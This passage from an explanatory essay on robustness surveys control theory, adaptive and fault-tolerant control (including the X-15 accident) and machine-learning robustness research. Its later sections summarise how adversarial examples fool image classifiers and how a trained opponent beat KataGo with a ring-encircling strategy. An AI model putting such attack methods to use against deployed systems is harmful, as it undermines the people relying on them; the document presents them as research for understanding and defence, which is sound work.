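In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) object that the disasters in this model come from maximising the average yield. They made the designer averse to large losses, which made the largest patches much smaller. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.888, and the risk of losing the whole forest disappeared. They conjecture that such a forest would also cope better with misplaced trees and unexpected sparks, though they didn't test this. Carlson and Doyle also mention accepting a lower yield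 as a common engineering strategy.

Newman and colleagues also found that the model fits real forest fires badly. In its two-dimensional version, fires above a given size become about 32 times rarer when that size increases tenfold, compared with only about three times rarer in records of real fires. This leaves the broader thesis with less evidence but doesn't refute it, since Carlson and Doyle stress that the model isn't meant to represent any specific system.

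Some studies in biology have tested the thesis directly. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) varied the parameters of three models of cell division to find out which parts were fragile. The fragile mechanisms included some targeted by drugs in cancer trials. But many systems have some parts that matter more than others, so this finding doesn't by itself show that the fragility resulted from robustness elsewhere.

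The phrase "robust yet fragile" covers several processes, and Bode's integral applies to only one of them. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, blame automated control for much of the fragility in complex systems, because a failure in the control system can do great harm. One of their examples is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, when the same software fault crashed both the main and backup computers. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4, and the rocket didn't need it at that stage of the flight. Removing it would have made the rocket safer without making it more fragile to anything else, so the failure didn't come from the kind of tradeoff that Bode's integral describes.

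Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, describes how natural selection puts less pressure on an organism's components when the organism reliably corrects their errors, so the components may become less reliable. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in biology, observes that a new component can be worth having despite bringing new vulnerabilities, if the conditions it protects against are more frequent or more damaging than those it makes worse. Control loops can also achieve this kind of net gain, because Bode's integral gives every frequency equal weight but disturbances don't occur equally at every frequency. Csete and Doyle advise designers to put the fragility where uncertainty is small.

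Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* that convincing explanations of network fragility were still lacking, and they offered evidence of a trade-off between robustness and performance in networks with linear dynamics. Bode's integral is a theorem about linear feedback loops, and its extension to cells, power grids and software is largely an analogy. It therefore doesn't show that making an AI system more robust in one respect must make it equally brittle in another.

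### Bounds instead of lists

Robust control and the metacognitive loop both deal with changes that nobody has described individually, but they need different information and offer different assurances.

| | Robust control | Perturbation tolerance through a metacognitive loop |
|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A nominal model and a limit on its error | Expectations about performance and a stock of responses |
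| Guarantee | Stability or stated performance for every system in the set | None |
| Does the controller change? | No | The loop can retrain, repair or replace parts of its host |
| Outside the planned range | The proof no longer applies, and the controller may fail without warning | The loop may notice the failure and try a response |

The difference between resisting a change and recovering from one is less sharp than the table suggests. When a car with integral feedback reaches a hill, it slows down and then returns to 100 km/h. That satisfies Anderson and Perlis's definition of perturbation tolerance, although the car has no metacognitive loop. But the controller restores only the car's speed, and it would keep applying its control rule even if the engine changed so much that the rule no longer worked.

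Failures outside the set can be sudden. Stein simulated an X-29 controller with a limit on how fast the aircraft's control surfaces could move. The aircraft responded normally to small commands, but once the surfaces reached that limit, a slightly larger command made it diverge. In February 1989, a prototype of the Gripen, an unstable Swedish fighter, crashed on landing. Before the official findings were out, Stein wrote that media reports blamed this kind of limit, not a hardware fault. A car is stable without control, so it only slows down on a hill too steep for its engine, whereas an unstable aircraft needs a working controller throughout its flight.

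The small-gain condition doesn't require designers to list everything that might affect a system. A worn engine, thin mountain air, a full boot and causes nobody has thought of are all covered if together they change the car's response by less than 50%. Anderson and Perlis are right that designers can list only some of the circumstances that might affect a system, but robust control undermines this step in the case for recovery when changes stay inside the set. Schmill and colleagues had a similar idea when they proposed classifying failures by their effects because there were too many causes to list. Robust control adds a proof, at least where a designer can measure the effect as a distance from a model.

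Many of the failures described in earlier sections can't be measured as a distance from the expected case. ALFRED can't treat an unknown word as a 30% error in a known one, and no limit on wheel speed would have helped the Grand Challenge vehicle recognize that it was facing a fence. Even for a car, someone has to choose the limit, and no proof can show that the real car will stay within it. The qualification problem therefore remains, because someone still has to judge whether the limit is wide enough.

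Widening the limit can also make the controller's corrections slower or weaker, because tolerating errors of up to 80% requires the closed loop's peak gain to be no more than 1.25. No design of this kind can tolerate a 100% error at the frequencies where the car follows its set speed closely, because the closed loop's gain there is about 1. A 100% error includes an engine that doesn't respond at all, which no throttle adjustment can correct. For large but less drastic changes, engineers can let the controller change during operation, as in adaptive and fault-tolerant control.

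## What happens when a controller changes itself?

Machines that change their own settings after a failure are much older than the metacognitive loop. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished one, the homeostat, in March 1948 at Barnwood House Hospital. He built it from four Royal Air Force bomb-control units.

Each unit had a pivoted magnet whose position controlled a current to the other units, so every magnet pushed the others. Depending on the strength and direction of those currents, the magnets either settled near the centre or swung to the end of their range. When a magnet moved too far from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to the next of 25 positions, each with a different random setting for the connections. The switches kept moving until the magnets settled. If somebody then reversed a wire, the switches started moving again and usually reached settings that let the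 magnets settle with the new wiring.

Ashby called this ultrastability. An organism survives only if its essential variables, such as body temperature, stay within limits. When one of them leaves its limits, an ultrastable system changes its own parameters until the variable returns. The grid-world agent that cleared its table after three violated expectations worked similarly, but it then learned from its rewards, whereas Ashby's homeostat only tried settings until one worked.

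The search is random, so it can work even when the cause of the trouble is unknown, but it can take a long time. The four switches have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. If one in 20 is stable, a random search needs 20 attempts on average. If ten such machines had to find stable combinations at the same moment, the search would need an average of 20¹⁰ attempts, or about ten trillion. Each failed attempt also leaves an essential variable outside its limits for a while, which is more dangerous for an animal than for this kind of machine.

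### Recovery from any state

In 1974 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra showed that a network of computers can recover from any state without a random search. He called this property self-stabilisation. One of his examples is a ring of computers that must take turns, perhaps because they share a printer.

Each computer stores a number and can read the number of the computer before it. Computer 0 has the turn when its number equals the last computer's, and it ends its turn by adding 1 to its number (going back to 0 after the highest number allowed). Any other computer has the turn when its number differs from the previous computer's, and it ends its turn by copying that number.

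Suppose there are four computers, the numbers run from 0 to 4, and a fault leaves the ring with 3, 1, 4, 1. Computers 1, 2 and 3 all have the turn. If computer 1 acts first, the ring becomes 3, 3, 4, 1, and only computers 2 and 3 have it. If computer 2 acts next, the ring becomes 3, 3, 3, 1, and only computer 3 has it. From then on, the turn passes around the ring normally. Dijkstra's method reaches normal operation from every starting state in a finite number of steps.

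The ring's ordinary rules also repair faults, so no computer detects a fault or decides to repair it. The guarantee covers faults that scramble the stored numbers but not the program, and it holds only if the computers keep running and no new fault occurs before the ring settles. The designer also has to define the correct states beforehand. Until the ring reaches a correct state, two computers may use the printer at once. A small fault can take as long to clear as one that scrambles every stored number.

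### Adaptive control

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) quotes a 1957 definition of an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters toward better performance. This definition would also fit the metacognitive loop. Much of the early interest in adaptive control came from autopilot designers, because a fast aircraft responds very differently at different speeds and altitudes.

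Some adaptive controllers estimate the properties of the plant (the system under control) and recalculate their own settings from the estimate. Others compare the plant's behavior with a reference model of how the plant should behave, and adjust their settings to reduce the difference. An early rule of the second kind, the MIT rule of 1958, moved each setting in the direction that reduced the squared difference. Engineers soon found that it could become unstable if the adjustments lagged too far behind the measurements, so theorists looked for rules they could prove stable.

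A small invented example shows how such a proof works. The plant has one variable x and one input u:

dx/dt = ax + bu

The controller has no values for a or b. It should make x follow a reference model, dxₘ/dt = −2xₘ + 2r, where r is the command. It applies u = θx + kr and can adjust the gains θ and k. If a and b are both 1, the plant behaves exactly like the model when θ = −3 and k = 2.

Then the motor loses half its strength, so b falls to 0.5. With the old gains, x settles at twice the command. The right gains are now −6 and 4. Nothing informs the controller of the fault, but it keeps adjusting both gains according to the error e = x − xₘ:

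dθ/dt = −γex  and  dk/dt = −γer

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. To prove that this works, define a quantity that combines the error with the distance of the gains from their right values:

V = e² + (b/γ)[(θ + 6)² + (k − 4)²]

In the time derivative of V, the terms containing the unknown gains cancel, leaving dV/dt = −4e². V can't fall below zero, and it keeps falling as long as there is an error, so for any bounded command the error must shrink towards zero. This proves perturbation tolerance, but it puts no limit on how long the error takes to shrink.

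The gains may never reach −6 and 4. With a constant command, any two gains that add up to −2 can hold x at the right value, so the controller might settle on −3.6 and 1.6. To learn more, it would have to vary the command. Annaswamy and Fradkov call this the problem of dual control, a term from the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum. A controller has to probe the plant to learn about it, but also act cautiously enough to keep the plant stable. A Q-learner that takes random actions to improve its table faces a similar trade-off.

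### Rohrs's warning

The proof assumes that the equation for the plant has the right form, that the designer knows whether b is positive or negative, and that no disturbance corrupts the measurements. If b had the opposite sign, perhaps because somebody had wired the motor backwards, each adjustment would tend to make the error worse. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a similar list for digital controllers and cites examples from 1979 onwards in which breaking such assumptions caused instability.

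*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) was the best-known attack. Unmodelled dynamics are parts of the plant's response that the model leaves out, such as the flexing of a wing or the lag of a valve, and every physical system has some. The paper concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence, because instability could result "with high probability".

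The trouble is that these rules multiply the error by another signal and add up the result over time. Suppose a faint hum in the measurements adds a sin ωt to the error and c sin ωt to the other signal. The product of these two terms is ac sin² ωt, which is never negative and averages ac/2, so the sum keeps growing and a gain drifts with it. If a is 0.1, c is 1 and the speed of adaptation is 1, the gain moves by 0.05 per second on average for as long as the hum lasts. A fixed linear controller doesn't have this problem, because a disturbance can move the output of a stable linear loop but can't make the loop unstable.

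The drift is dangerous because some gains make the system unstable. In what later papers call the Rohrs counterexample, the designer models the plant as 2/(s + 1), which has a time constant of one second. With ordinary feedback, this model is stable however high the gain. The real plant has an extra factor of 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which adds a lag of only about 0.13 seconds but makes the system unstable at a gain of about 17. If the gain started at 1 and drifted up by 0.05 a second, the system would work for more than five minutes before oscillating out of control.

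Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) softened the verdict in the journal version of their paper, limiting it to the algorithms as they appeared in the literature. They called for research into how the adaptive systems already in use differed from those algorithms. One proposed remedy was to vary the command enough for the controller to learn the right gains. They accepted that this could help, but warned that the resulting tolerance might be extremely small and that commands at the wrong frequencies would cause instability.

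Other replies changed the adjustment rule. A dead zone stops all adjustment while the error is smaller than the expected noise. Leakage constantly pulls each gain back towards a preset value. If the pull is 1% of the distance per second, a drift of 0.05 per second stops once the gain is 5 away from the preset value. Projection keeps each gain within fixed limits, so a limit of 10 would keep the gain in the counterexample well below 17. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proved that projection keeps a simple adaptive system bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) treated larger linear systems in which the controller can measure every state variable.

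Each repair has a drawback. A dead zone also prevents the controller from adapting to real faults that cause only small errors, and leakage pulls gains away from correct values. Projection requires the designer to know a safe range of gains that includes one that works. The designer therefore still needs bounds, as in robust control, but here they limit how far the controller may change itself.

### The X-15 accident

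Self-adjustment had already failed in another way on the X-15, a rocket-powered research plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. The plane's control surfaces became less effective as the air thinned, so the controller needed a much higher gain near the edge of space than lower down. One of the three X-15s carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate, then lowered it just enough to keep the oscillation small. It therefore needed neither air measurements nor an accurate model of the aircraft.

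NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reviews 65 flights with the MH-96, an adaptive controller. Pilots rated its handling about the same as that of the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s, but better in thin air. It also kept working when engineers coated one side of the tail with half an inch of experimental material.

But the part that adjusted the gain relied on detecting oscillations within a certain frequency band. Large commands pushed the electronics to their limits, which hid those oscillations, so the controller kept raising the gain past the point of stability. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

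On November 15, 1967, the aircraft crashed and killed its pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. At about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment on the wingtip began arcing and disturbed the electrical system. The aircraft drifted off its heading and, after passing its highest point, went into a spin. Adams came out of the spin in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth between their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that.

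In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reanalysed the accident with a simulation, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and began to spin, and the MH-96 went into its oscillation. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft recovered from the same fault and completed its flight. Dydek and colleagues conclude that such a controller would have made all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights safe.

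That conclusion is too strong. The 80% loss is an assumption, and the simulation didn't reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings before the spin or Adams's recovery from it. The new controller's equations also include an unknown loss of control effectiveness and a limit on how far the surfaces can move, so its designers had prepared it for the kind of fault they then tested. The simulation shows that adaptive control had improved since the 1960s, at least for known kinds of fault.

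The MH-96 was also only part of the cause. Barshi and colleagues say the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had called it off when they saw clear signs of malfunction. But they attribute the break-up to the oscillating control surfaces, and think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the MH-96 off when he took manual control. According to Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, no other aerospace accident has killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. We can't infer much about the safety of such vehicles from this without knowing how many flights they have made.

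The MH-96 was one feedback loop wrapped around another. It measured oscillation and adjusted the gain, and it failed on those earlier flights when saturation hid the oscillation. A metacognitive loop has the same structure, so it too can respond to a false measurement or make a second change before the first has had time to work.

NASA later gave adaptation a smaller role in its design for the Space Launch System, a large rocket. A fixed controller steers the rocket, and an adaptive part raises the gain if the rocket strays too far from its course and lowers it if unwanted oscillations appear (NASA, 2015). Engineers tested the software on an F/A-18 jet in 2013, flying more than 100 paths that imitated the rocket's.

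### Finding the fault first

Adaptive controllers adjust continuously without identifying what has failed. Active fault-tolerant control adds a diagnosis. It calculates residuals, the differences between sensor measurements and a model's predictions. A large residual signals a fault, the pattern of residuals indicates which fault, and the system then switches to a controller that works without the failed part. Passive fault-tolerant control uses a single fixed controller that can withstand every fault on a list. This avoids misdiagnosis, but the controller has to be cautious even when nothing is broken.

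Suppose a rover compares its wheel speed with both the speed its motor model predicts and the speed its camera measures from the passing ground.

| Fault | Wheel speed and motor model | Wheel speed and camera |
|---|---|---|
| Weak motor | Disagree | Agree |
| Broken wheel sensor | Disagree | Disagree |
| Wheels spinning in place | Agree | Disagree |
| Broken camera | Agree | Disagree |

The rover can identify the first two faults, and could respond to a broken wheel sensor by relying on the camera. The last two produce the same pattern, so the rover needs another measurement to tell whether it is stuck or has a bad camera. The Grand Challenge vehicle at the fence, with its wheels still turning, would have belonged in the third row.

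Because residuals are noisy, reducing false alarms delays the detection of real faults. If a residual normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 and the alarm sounds whenever it is more than 3 from zero, about 0.27% of healthy readings trigger it. At ten readings a second, that is about 97 false alarms an hour. Requiring three readings in a row beyond the threshold cuts the rate to less than one a month if the noise in each reading is independent, but adds 0.2 seconds to every real detection.

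A delay of 0.2 seconds hardly matters for a slow rover. But deviations in the X-29, the unstable jet, could grow at a rate of 6 per second without control, so the same delay would let a deviation grow by a factor of e^(6 × 0.2), or about 3.3. An aircraft like that needs a basic controller that can keep it stable during the diagnosis.

Switching controllers can also set off new alarms. If the model still predicts the behaviour of the undamaged machine, the residual stays large after a successful repair, and the system may switch again. Designers can prevent this by updating the model and imposing a waiting period, as the graded learner in the grid world did. A longer wait reduces needless switches but delays the response to a second fault.

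### Rovers that detect and spacecraft that wait

Work on Endurance, a proposed lunar rover that would drive thousands of kilometres across the far side of the Moon, shows that the first step is still hard. In *Supervised and Unsupervised Methods for Detecting Anomalies*, a 2026 paper from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Claridge, Patterson and colleagues divide the task of keeping such a rover healthy into five functions: detecting an anomaly, locating it, diagnosing its cause, predicting its course and responding. They built and tested only the first two.

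One of their detectors was a neural network trained to reproduce normal readings from 332 data channels, so that a badly reproduced reading signalled an anomaly. In data from 30 hours of driving in the California desert, it caught five of the 18 problems the operators had noted with the rover's movement. It also reacted when the rover tipped over, but this didn't count as a detection because the operators had logged the event 15 minutes late.

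In 13 of the 18 notes, the operators wrote that the rover was stuck, for example in a bush, a ditch or rocks. The detector flagged only two of these, and in both cases the rover got stuck later than the operators had written, so the alarms may have had another cause. Claridge and colleagues suggest that the data may not contain enough information to show that a rover is stuck. They add that people often stepped in when the rover met an obstacle.

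Claridge and colleagues trained another detector on simulated faults in the rover's power and heating systems. It caught at least 93% of the faulty readings for every type of fault, usually within about two seconds. But only 10 to 16% of its alarms were correct, or between five and nine false alarms for every correct one. By Anderson and colleagues' rule, responding to every alarm would be worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct response were more than five to nine times the harm of a false one. The detector uses a simple model with a fixed threshold, and Claridge and colleagues expect to improve on it, but for now it would be unwise to let such a detector reconfigure a rover by itself.

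When a spacecraft can't determine what is wrong, it usually enters a safe mode. It stops nonessential work, turns its solar panels towards the Sun if it has them, tries to keep contact with Earth and waits for instructions. Anderson and colleagues recommended a similar response for a system that can't diagnose its own problem.

New Horizons went into safe mode on July 4, 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Its main computer had overloaded while compressing data and storing new commands at the same time. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer and radioed Earth, and engineers had it back on schedule by July 7. For the flyby, they changed its instructions so that after a fault it would try to fix the problem and rejoin the schedule instead of waiting for help. A message to Earth and the reply would have taken about nine hours, and the spacecraft would have been far past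 Pluto by then.

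## How does machine learning define robustness?

Most machine-learning research on robustness takes the same approach as robust control. Researchers specify a set of changes, then train one fixed model to perform well across the set. The changes might be tiny alterations to an image, blur in photographs, patients from another hospital, or different physics for a robot. Some definitions measure robustness by the model's average result across the set, and others by its worst.

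### Tiny changes to an image

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make accurate neural networks mislabel images. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on such images to make them more resistant, a method known as adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its goal as

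min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and f is a network with parameters θ. The loss L is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no colour value may change by more than ε. For each image, the formula takes the change within that limit that gives the highest loss, then averages these losses over the data (E). Training adjusts the parameters to make this average as small as possible.

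Suppose a network gives an image's correct label a probability of 90%, but some permitted change to the image would lower this to 10%. With the usual loss, −ln p, the original image has a loss of 0.11 and the altered one 2.3. Ordinary training would try to reduce the loss on the original image, while adversarial training tries to reduce the loss on the altered one.

Nobody can check every permitted change, so adversarial training searches for a bad one. It typically moves the colour values in ten small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that goes past the limit. With this search, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation.

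The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values, and ε is usually 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. The RobustBench leaderboard compares models by clean accuracy, their score on unaltered photographs, and robust accuracy, the share of photographs they still label correctly under a standard group of attacks. In April 2026 it included these results:

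| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best model (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Even with the best model, an attacker can turn a correct answer into a wrong one on about one photograph in five. The true figure could be higher, because a stronger attack may exist. A model called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under the standard attacks but 73.10% under a stronger one.

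Larger models and more data improve robustness slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images and predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level by scale alone would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. They also found that people scored about 90% on the attacked images, because some changes within the limit altered a picture so much that its original label no longer applied.

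### Guarantees

Certified methods prove that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's answer, which tests against known attacks cannot prove. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a certified method that works with large networks. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and outputs the label that the network chooses most often. A small change to the image barely changes the range of noisy copies, so it can change the label counts only slightly.

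If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the probability of the leading label and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up, the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is now the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 90% and p₂ is 10%, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. In practice, the probabilities are estimated by sampling, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

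One smoothed classifier achieved 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes of length up to 127/255, or about 0.5. Within that limit, an attacker who spread the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet picture could move each value by only a third of a brightness level, while an attacker who changed a single value could move it by half its range.

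The proofs are weaker for the set that RobustBench uses. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a change of length 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. A smoothed classifier has to certify this longer radius to cover the set. According to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), the best certified accuracy from smoothing was 62.6% for a limit of 2/255 and 25.2% for 8/255.

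### Different data

Many failures happen without an attacker. Corruption tests add noise, blur, fog or compression to ordinary pictures, and *RobustBench* has a separate ranking for them. Subpopulation tests change the mix within a class, for example by training a network on some breeds of dog and testing it on others. Both measure the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. The test's designers choose the set of changes, which is a list of corruptions or groups.

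Distributionally robust optimisation uses such a set during training:

min_θ max_{Q ∈ U} E_Q[L]

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to minimise its average loss under the worst distribution in U, a set of possible data distributions. Suppose 95% of a diagnostic program's training cases come from a large hospital and 5% from a small one. Model A is wrong on 2% of cases at the large hospital and 40% at the small one, so its overall error rate is 3.9%. Model B is wrong on 6% and 10%, or 6.2% overall. Ordinary training would favour A. If U contains every possible mix of the two hospitals, the worst mix for both models consists entirely of the small hospital's cases, so the robust method would choose B. These error rates are not a good guide to how either model would perform at a third hospital with a different scanner.

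### Different physics

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. In each state, the agent chooses an action, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain that the standard model requires these probabilities to be known exactly. A robust version replaces them with an uncertainty set P of possible transition models and looks for the policy π with the best worst-case return:

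max_π min_{p ∈ P} E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step and γ is the discount factor, as in Q-learning.

Suppose a rover earns 100 points for reaching its destination. It loses 10 points for taking a short route over sand, which has an estimated 5% chance of trapping it, though the true chance could be as high as 30%. It loses 20 points for taking a long route over rock, where the estimated chance is 1% and could be as high as 2%. If the estimates are right, the expected score is 85 points on sand and 79 on rock. In the worst case, it is 60 on sand and 78 on rock. A robust planner therefore takes the long route, which scores 6 points less on average than the short one if the estimates are right.

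*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes rectangularity, an assumption that makes robust decision problems much easier to solve. It lets the worst case be chosen separately for each state and action, which can make a planner too cautious. If rain makes sand firmer but rock more slippery, the planner may prepare for loose sand and slippery rock on the same day, even though the two never occur together.

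In domain randomisation, engineers train a robot's controller in many simulators with different friction, weights, lighting or sensor delays, hoping that the real world falls within that range. The controller usually learns to do well on average across the simulators, so it may still fail badly in a few. A controller with memory may also learn to infer the friction from the robot's first movements and adjust, which is closer to recovery than to resistance.

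### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained only to exploit KataGo's mistakes. This opponent won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat the opponent.

Its main strategy is to lead KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo fails to defend the ring in time. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

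In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was already in place: KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training games. For the second, the team ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other. For the third, they built a new program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table gives results with the defended program searching 65,536 positions per move. About 64 are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

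| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

Training on ring positions stopped the original attack completely, and the nine rounds made new attacks harder to find. One attacker that used less than 5% of the defender's training compute won 81% of its games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the defender searched 4,096.

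But the defended programs didn't learn to handle the ring attack in general. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, and Tseng and colleagues say that people find all of them about equally easy to handle. Another attack got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and a rule against repeating positions then prevented it from recapturing.

These losses show that a system can play well on average and still have a weakness that a beginner could learn to avoid. The opponents had all searched for such a weakness, so the losses don't show that KataGo often fails badly in ordinary games.

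### Why do trained models fail this way?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. Training reinforces the use of any pattern that improves accuracy, and a faint texture may be as useful to a network as an animal's ears. An attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a tiny change to the image.

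To test this, they slightly altered each training picture until an ordinary network misclassified it, then relabelled it with the network's wrong answer. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal ones. When the wrong labels were random, it scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. When each class had its own fixed wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog, it scored 43.7%. The second result is more persuasive, because any visible dog features would have taught the network to call real dogs cats. The invisible changes must have carried real information about cats.

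This doesn't explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of one network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the invisible patterns are useful in general, since a generally useful pattern should also help a network learn a good representation of images.

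Another explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that an attacker can change one feature by nudging many unrelated features that overlap with it. For example, if 100 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.2 raises "dog" by 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1. This is compatible with the invisible-patterns explanation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that adversarial training makes a network drop the fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less.

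*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. It examines the set of all images that a network confidently labels "cat", including images that look like noise to people. By one measure, this set has about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. By another, the figures are at least 500 and about 20. A set with so many dimensions passes close to almost every image, so a small change to a dog picture is enough to make the network label it "cat". Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions.

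The sampling method may partly explain that correlation. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each set by starting from random noise and changing it until the network was confident. If a network is easy to fool, the noise needs little change, so the samples stay almost as varied as the noise they started from. The high dimension would then be another measure of how easily the network is fooled rather than a separate cause.

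Shortcuts explain failures that don't depend on tiny changes. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data for the wrong reason. It can be easily visible to people. For example, a system that recognises cows by the grass behind them fails on a photo of a cow on a beach. The Go results fit this explanation fairly well. KataGo's developer suggested that the program judges a group's safety by a local rule that fails on large rings. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, so its opponent usually had the same weakness and would seldom exploit the mistake. The developer attributed the local rule to the type of network, but the vision transformer had the same weakness, which makes self-play training a more likely cause.

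### Does robustness have to reduce accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the two conflict for some tasks. In their example, a classifier predicts a label of +1 or −1 from one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it points the right way 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 changes each mean to −0.03, and the average then points the right way only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't reverse it, and a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust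 accuracy. For this task, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on real image collections, because the classes are well separated. In CIFAR-10's training set, the two most similar pictures from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one colour value, while the attacker can move each value by only 0.031. They prove that when classes are this far apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Their classifier picks the class with the nearest member, which requires knowing the distance to every possible picture of each class. Nobody has those distances, and the proof doesn't show how to train such a classifier without them.

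A newer theorem has a similar gap. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) consider classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary between two classes. They show that adversarial training moves the boundary from its most accurate position by at most a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. Dividing ε by 100 would therefore divide this limit by 100 for a smooth boundary and by 10 for one with corners. With finite data, however, their guarantee requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 pictures and an ε of 8/255, it would require more than 10^6,900 examples, ignoring constants.

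With current methods, robustness reduces accuracy. The leaderboard understates the loss because its undefended network is an old one, only 1.1 points more accurate on clean pictures than the best robust model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% clean accuracy, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same or a very similar design.

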